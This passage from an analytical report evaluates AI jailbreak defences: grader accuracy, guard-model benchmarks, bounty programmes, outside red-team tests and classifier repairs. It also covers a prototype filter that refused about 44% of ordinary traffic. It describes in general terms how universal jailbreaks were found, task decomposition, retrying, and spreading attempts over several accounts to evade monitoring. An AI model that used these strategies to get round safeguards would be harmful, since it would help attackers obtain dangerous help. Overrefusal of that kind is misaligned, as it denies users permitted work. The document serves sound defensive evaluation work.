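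Mu compared six published graders with human judgements on two sets, of 400 and 330 responses. JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores each one, did best on both sets. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 92.3% and 95.2% of responses, and it wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of failed attacks as successes. JailbreakBench's grader, which gives one overall verdict, did much worse. On the second set, which contains no refusals, only 64.7% of the successes it reported were real. Splitting the judgement into parts seems to help, which supports using a rubric, although Mu didn't test Anthropic's version.

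Even a small error rate in the grader can make a classifier look more useful than it is. Suppose 1,000 attacks all produce useless answers, and the grader wrongly marks 3.9% of them as harmful. Without a classifier, 39 attacks appear to succeed. If a classifier blocks 900 of the answers, the grader scores only the remaining 100 and marks about four as harmful. The classifier then appears to have prevented 35 harmful answers, although none of the original 1,000 were harmful.

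The choice of grader can matter even more. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight language models the same responses and the same four-class rubric. On the main test sets, the highest reported share of responses that complied with the request was 22 to 25 times the lowest. Three fairly small models caused most of the difference by labelling compliant responses as evasive. One of them labelled none of 900 responses as compliant, yet agreed with the reference grader on 78% of items. Without those three, the highest share was still 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest, so two studies of the same system could easily report attack success rates that differ by a factor of two.

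### Public benchmarks for open guard models

Researchers usually test open guard models on public sets of prompts and prewritten responses, where the responses already have safety labels. The guard model labels each response, and the researchers compare its label with the existing one. Lenin and colleagues collected results for about 17 guard models on six English sets. The table gives the F1 scores of three of these models.

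| Test set | Responses | Unsafe | Llama Guard 4 12B | Qwen3Guard 8B | HaloGuard 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HarmBench** | 400 | 50.0% | 83.3 | 87.2 | 96.4 |
| **SafeRLHF** | 5,978 | 55.2% | 42.5 | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| **BeaverTails** | 3,021 | 57.4% | 68.6 | 86.6 | 83.0 |
| **WildGuardTest** | 1,689 | 16.7% | 66.4 | 78.9 | 71.9 |
| **Aegis 2.0** | 813 | 48.5% | 63.7 | 86.1 | 83.5 |
| **XSTest-Response** | 446 | 17.5% | 88.9 | 92.1 | 85.4 |
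| **Average** | | | 68.9 | 83.6 | 83.6 |

Lenin and colleagues developed HaloGuard and took the other models' scores from earlier reports. HaloGuard and Qwen3Guard tie only because the average gives HarmBench's 400 responses as much weight as SafeRLHF's 5,978. Weighting each benchmark by its number of responses gives HaloGuard a score of 81.4 and Qwen3Guard 77.9. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) weights its eight response benchmarks this way, so its averages aren't comparable with those in the table.

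F1 also does not show how much harm a guard model misses. HaloGuard missed 19.5% of the unsafe responses across the six sets, but it missed 6.4% on XSTest-Response and 30.1% on WildGuardTest. It also flagged 14.3% of the safe responses, and raising the threshold to reduce these false positives would make it miss even more unsafe responses.

Some apparent misses come from wrong labels in the test set. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors made by an intermediate version of HaloGuard and considered about two-thirds of them genuine. They attributed 19.4% to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1% to differences in policy, with some errors counted under two causes. A developer reviewing its own model has a reason to be lenient, but even half as many wrong labels would matter more than the tiny gaps between the leading models.

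All six scores combine many kinds of harm, so they don't show how often a guard model misses CBRN or drug instructions. Lenin and colleagues list drugs only as one of several subjects where their first version missed subtly harmful answers, and they give no rate. The sets may also be too small to measure such misses well. If a quarter of HarmBench's 200 unsafe responses concerned weapons or drugs, a guard model could catch all 50 and still have a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

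Anthropic's held-out set has the opposite weakness. It contains thousands of attacks on one dangerous subject but only ten underlying questions.

### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its items, or close copies of them, were in the classifier's training data. The classifier can then score well by recognizing familiar text. For example, *GuardNet* (2026) describes an attack detector with an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data. On a newer set of 200 prompts, its F1 was zero.

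*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found a similar drop for Qwen3Guard 8B, from 91.0% accuracy on 1,300 public prompts to 33.8% on 145 prompts written for the study. The new prompts were probably harder for any guard model, because they used professional-sounding contexts while most of the public ones were openly harmful. Contamination is another possible explanation. Both studies tested prompts, so the drop for responses could be larger or smaller.

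Removing copies from the training data doesn't fully solve the problem, because researchers also use test results to decide what to change. Lenin and colleagues used the six test sets to choose HaloGuard's thresholds. To check how much this raised the scores, they chose thresholds on half of each set and tested them on the other half, which lowered the average F1 only from 83.6 to 83.3. This check doesn't measure the effect of the extra training data, which they designed partly around errors on the same sets.

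The same few sets also appear in many papers. *GLiGuard* (2026) and *ConsisGuard* (2026) both test on responses from HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails and XSTest. If developers keep only the changes that raise scores on these sets, guard models will gradually fit the sets better without necessarily improving on anything else.

### What a fixed set cannot show

A single miss rate doesn't show whether the misses have something in common. Suppose two classifiers each miss 5% of the attacks in the same test set. One misses a few attacks of every kind, while the other misses every attack that uses one technique. The second is much more dangerous, because anyone who learns that technique can reuse it for many questions. Researchers can check for this by reporting results for each technique, but only for techniques already in the set.

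Fixed test sets are better suited to comparing versions of the same system. Sharma and colleagues recommend keeping tests for particular kinds of jailbreak, so that a better overall result doesn't hide a new weakness.

A fixed test counts each prompt once, while a real user who gets blocked can try again. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier, 14 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one harmful answer. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers can learn from each block.

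## Testing against users who adapt

An adaptive user changes their requests in response to what gets blocked, and can keep trying for weeks. Developers therefore use fixed test sets but also pay people to attack the whole system, and they measure how much effort a successful attack takes.

### What retries do to a miss rate

When Sharma and colleagues replayed prompts from their bounty programme, 0.5% of the attacks got past the model's refusals and both classifiers. If every attempt independently had this chance, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

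$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^n$$

An attacker who makes 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The chance would reach 50% after 139 attempts and 95% after 598. A miss rate ten times lower would cut the chance over 200 attempts to about 10%, but 2,000 attempts would bring it back to 63%.

An attacker who only repeats a blocked prompt will do worse than the formula predicts, because the system will usually block it again. The misses may also have a common cause. Suppose only one of 200 attack methods works, but it works on every question. A fixed test with one prompt per method would again give a miss rate of 0.5%. An attacker who tried the methods in random order would find the working one after about 100 attempts on average, and could then get every further answer on the first try. If successes were spread at random instead, ten answers would take about 2,000 attempts.

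This is why testers look mainly for universal jailbreaks. Someone who has one can use the guarded model almost as if it had no safeguards.

Retrying can expose an attacker, because many failed attempts leave a flag. An attacker could collect more flags in an afternoon than the few dozen a chemist might wrongly receive in a year. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the developer suspends an account after 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success falls to 22%. An attacker with four accounts can again make 200 attempts, so how well a ban works depends on how hard it is to open a new account.

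OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all monitor account behaviour, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), but bans can come too late. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon*, summarizing a 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade the previous summer. OpenAI banned accounts over such exchanges. Experts who later read some of the conversations judged some of the information dangerously accurate, so at least some of those users already had their answers.

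An attacker with a long task also needs many correct answers and often can't recognize a wrong one. A paid tester gets a grade for each answer, but someone who wants to use the instructions has to follow them to find out whether they work, which is slow, expensive and possibly dangerous.

### The first bounty programme

For the programme behind the 2025 paper, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that organizes rewards for people who find security flaws. The programme received 800 applications and invited 405 people. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Each tester had the same ten questions about CBRN weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it got the model to answer.

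Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours on this (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active tester. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is a cautious figure from the low end of that interval.

The testers submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. When the researchers required the same detail as the unguarded model's answers, no report answered more than five questions, and the best tester answered six across all their reports.

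More than 30 reports answered the easiest question at half detail, but only four answered the hardest, so a developer could make the same system look strong or weak by choosing different questions. Sharma and colleagues recommend questions that a real attacker would need answered. This is sensible, but choosing them requires some knowledge of how an attack would proceed.

The programme helped the testers in ways that a real attacker couldn't count on. Anthropic described the system's design to them, and for most of the programme they could resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed. But the programme gave them little reason to improve an answer that had already reached half detail, because half detail was enough to get paid. People with more time, money or expertise might have got further.

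The most important limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic and was too strict to deploy. The result is good evidence that a very strict filter can withstand a few thousand hours of paid attacks, but much weaker evidence that a filter chemists and students could tolerate would do the same.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. On the third day, Anthropic began offering $10,000 to the first person to get answers to all eight and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

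The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline, because it needed changes for some questions and used parts of the answer to get the last one. The other two participants got answers to all eight questions, but not with a single method that met the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

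The participants found a universal jailbreak with somewhat less total effort than the testers had spent on the prototype without finding one. The comparison is rough because the questions, the rewards and probably the strictness of the classifiers differed. Still, it fits the suspicion that the prototype was hard to jailbreak partly because it refused so much. In its 2026 summary of this work, Anthropic reports one universal jailbreak from a bounty programme, presumably the demonstration.

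The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week so people could learn to beat them. Anthropic says that in normal use it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and could update the classifiers when it found a weakness. The average participant had almost 900 exchanges in a week, presumably nearly all attempts to get chemical-weapons answers. Such an account should be easy to notice, although an attacker who knew this could work more slowly or use several accounts.

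The grader mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic estimates that a better procedure would have changed the result of 0.26% of all gradings. Most affected users ran the grader again. Anthropic also regraded the submissions of the two people who had stopped one level short, and the number of winners stayed at four.

### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues later ran similar campaigns against the four successive systems in their 2026 paper. They counted a jailbreak as a serious vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Because the campaigns differed in size, the researchers compared serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The last column of the table adds a 95% confidence interval calculated from their counts.

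| System | Queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Input and output classifiers** | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| **Exchange classifier** | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| **Cascade of two language models** | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| **Probe, then a language model** | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

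The intervals come from modeling the vulnerabilities as a Poisson process, the standard model for rare events that happen independently at a constant rate. If testers find one vulnerability, the expected number could plausibly be from 0.025 to 5.57. Dividing both limits by 198, the number of queries in thousands, gives the interval in the last row.

The newest system had the lowest rate, and Anthropic calls it the company's most robust so far. But its interval overlaps most of the first system's. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities, so finding only one isn't very surprising. If the two systems were equally easy to break, the new one would have at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time.

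Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the first system, a split at least this favourable would happen only about 4% or 5% of the time. This is moderately good evidence that the newer designs improve on separate input and output classifiers. There is only weak evidence that the probe made the system harder to break than the earlier cascade, since the comparison rests on one vulnerability against five. A better-supported reason to use the probe is that it needs much less compute.

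Other differences between the campaigns could have raised or lowered the rates. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers practice questions with their rubrics, and offered up to $35,000, with a larger share for universal jailbreaks. These changes probably helped the testers, and if so, the rates understate the improvement. The guarded model also changed between campaigns. The intervals are also too narrow, because one skilled tester can find several related vulnerabilities in a row.

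The time testers needed to find a jailbreak is a more intuitive measure. Four jailbreaks got the first system to answer all eight questions at half detail, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each. They found one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. Testers took an average of 33 hours to find each of the cascade's five serious vulnerabilities, and 30 hours to find the only one in the newest system.

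Cunningham and colleagues point out that no other system had a minimum discovery time as high as 30 hours. But this comparison adds little, because the minimum of 13 discovery times will usually be lower than a single time drawn from the same distribution. The researchers prefer the rate per query because the other measures depend more on how much testing each system received.

Queries are also an imperfect measure of effort. Testers averaged more than 110 queries an hour over an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system, so they probably sent many of them automatically. A tester who sends thousands of nearly identical prompts lowers the vulnerability rate without making the system safer.

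Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the newest system, even one that gave only half the detail. For the cascade, Cunningham and colleagues claim only that no jailbreak answered all the questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. They add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty programme had missed these in 569,000 queries. When a programme finds no universal jailbreak, that is therefore evidence about what its participants could do, and stronger attackers may still find one.

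### What a successful attack is worth

The two disguises cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. These drops are more serious than they look, because each question has four options and guessing gives 25%. The first disguise removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about 85%.

This loss of accuracy is a real protection against attackers who can't check the answers. If a task requires ten correct answers in a row and accuracy is the same as on GPQA, the milder disguise cuts the chance of getting all ten from about 5% to 0.08%. A developer can't rely on this, though, because attackers may find disguises that reduce accuracy less, and a more capable guarded model may lose less accuracy when working through one.

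A user can also spread a harmful task over separate requests that each look innocent. Sharma and colleagues report that some testers in the first bounty programme tried this. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time may score every exchange correctly and still miss the harm, so neither a lower threshold nor a better classifier of the same kind solves the problem. The developer has to look at many exchanges together, and even that fails if the user divides them among accounts or companies. The attacker has to know which pieces to ask for and how to put them together, so this approach suits an expert better than the novice whom these classifiers are mainly meant to stop.

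Sharma and colleagues used their multi-step model, with its 95% and 50% chances of completing a step, to estimate how much protection their bounty results imply. Because their best tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, they assume that an attacker gets a detailed answer at 60% of the steps and a half-detailed one at the rest. The average chance of success at each step is:

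$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.50 = 0.77$$

With an unguarded model, the attacker's chance of success is 0.95 at every step. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, without safeguards and 0.77⁵⁰, or about 0.0002%, with them. The classifiers reduce the attacker's chance of finishing by a factor of about 36,000.

The paper reports that the median reduction is by a factor of about 100,000. The figure is probably this high because it is a median instead of an average. A typical attacker gets 20 half-detailed answers out of 50, and each one divides the chance of success by 1.9, for a total reduction by a factor of about 376,000. For a lucky attacker who gets only 12, the factor is about 2,200. Lucky attackers raise the average chance of success but hardly affect the median. To estimate how many attacks will succeed, a developer should use the average, which gives the smaller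 reduction.

Both figures hold only if one failed step ends the attempt. The next table shows what happens over 50 steps if the attacker can recover. In the second row, the attacker recovers from half of all failed steps. In the last two rows, they can retry a failed step once and twice, respectively, with the same chance of success each time.

| After a failed step | Success without safeguards | Success with classifiers | Reduction |
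|---|---|---|---|
| **The attempt ends** | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 36,000 times |
| **Half of failures are rescued** | 28% | 0.22% | 127 times |
| **One retry** | 88% | 6.6% | 13 times |
| **Two retries** | 99.4% | 54% | 1.8 times |

Two retries per step remove almost all of the protection. This calculation overstates the attacker's chances, because someone who failed for lack of a detail will probably fail again without it, and each retry takes time and materials. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts could recover from some errors by asking further questions. The process may also have fewer steps, and with ten steps and no retries, the reduction is only about eightfold.

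The success rates are also uncertain. They come from the best of more than a hundred testers, which makes the estimate cautious, but that tester faced the prototype that was too strict to deploy. If an attacker had a universal jailbreak that gave fully detailed and accurate answers, the chance of success at each step would return to 0.95 and the protection would disappear. The model helps show why partial answers are less useful to an attacker when there are many steps, but I would not use it to estimate the size of the risk.

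### Tests by outside organizations

Anthropic designed and paid for all the campaigns above, so tests by other organizations are a useful check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although the expert time needed to find them is rising for certain models and types of request. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable report finds* (2025) puts the increase at roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours.

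A 40-fold increase is a large improvement, but several hours is still less than an expert's working day, and less than the 27 to 100 hours that testers reported for universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's campaigns. AISI's testers may be more skilled, and they tested different systems against different criteria, so these figures can't show which developer's safeguards are stronger.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared four companies' flagship models for FAR.AI, a research organization that tests AI systems. They ran 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled with expert guidance on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these domains.

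One model had 63 universal jailbreaks in the random set and 385 in the expert set, and another had 18 and 231. The researchers estimate that finding one by random search would cost about $58 for the weaker model and $278 for the other. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker stopped by one company's safeguards can therefore go to another company, which limits how much any single developer's classifiers can reduce the overall risk.

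The two zeros are encouraging, but they don't rule out universal jailbreaks. If none of 1,000 random jailbreaks works, the share that would work could still be as high as about 0.3%. The techniques in the test can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so even a much smaller share would leave many working combinations. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that change in response to the model's answers, so their test, though demanding, doesn't measure what an adaptive user could do.

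Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, from June 2026, says that the US government, AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff had spent a total of thousands of hours attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak for its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic still expects someone to find one eventually, and it doubts that any company can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak.

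Attacks that work on fewer questions are easier to find. Digital Trends reports that researchers at Cisco, a networking company, got potentially dangerous answers from major chatbots within five turns of conversation. This is compatible with FAR.AI's zeros, because a method that works on one question may not work on most others.

### Repair after a discovery

When a developer learns of a jailbreak, it can add examples of the attack to the classifier's training data and retrain the classifier. Retraining the guarded model to refuse the same attacks seems less reliable. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that this training didn't consistently carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code.

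The best-documented recent repair to a model's safeguards concerns cybersecurity, not weapons. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Claude Fable 5 to do cybersecurity work that its safeguards should have blocked. Their finding led to the US export controls of 12 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

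The new classifier also flags more of ordinary users' harmless requests during routine programming. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report. An attacker who knows about the repair will try another technique, which may have a quite different success rate.

Anthropic argues that the original finding was minor, because several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. It also says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested the safeguards before and after the repair, agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's view would be stronger evidence if it came from a published CAISI evaluation with results, instead of from the company whose product CAISI tested.

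Disagreement over the finding's severity led Anthropic to propose a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on added capability. A universal jailbreak for weapons questions that had already spread online could score high on all four.

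Fixing jailbreaks quickly matters most when the attacker's task is long. OpenAI estimates that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of interaction with an AI system, so one short-lived jailbreak may not be enough. Suppose an attacker needs 12 weeks of help and the developer fixes every jailbreak within two weeks. The attacker then needs at least six in succession. Finding six would take 180 hours at 30 hours each, which a determined group could manage, or 600 hours at 100 hours each.

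This protection depends on the developer noticing the jailbreak. A successful attack may not trigger the classifier, so the developer may have to find it through outside reports, later review of stored conversations, or earlier failed attempts. Anthropic gives this as a reason for keeping Fable conversations for 30 days. An attacker who developed a method in few attempts and told nobody could use it for much longer than two weeks.
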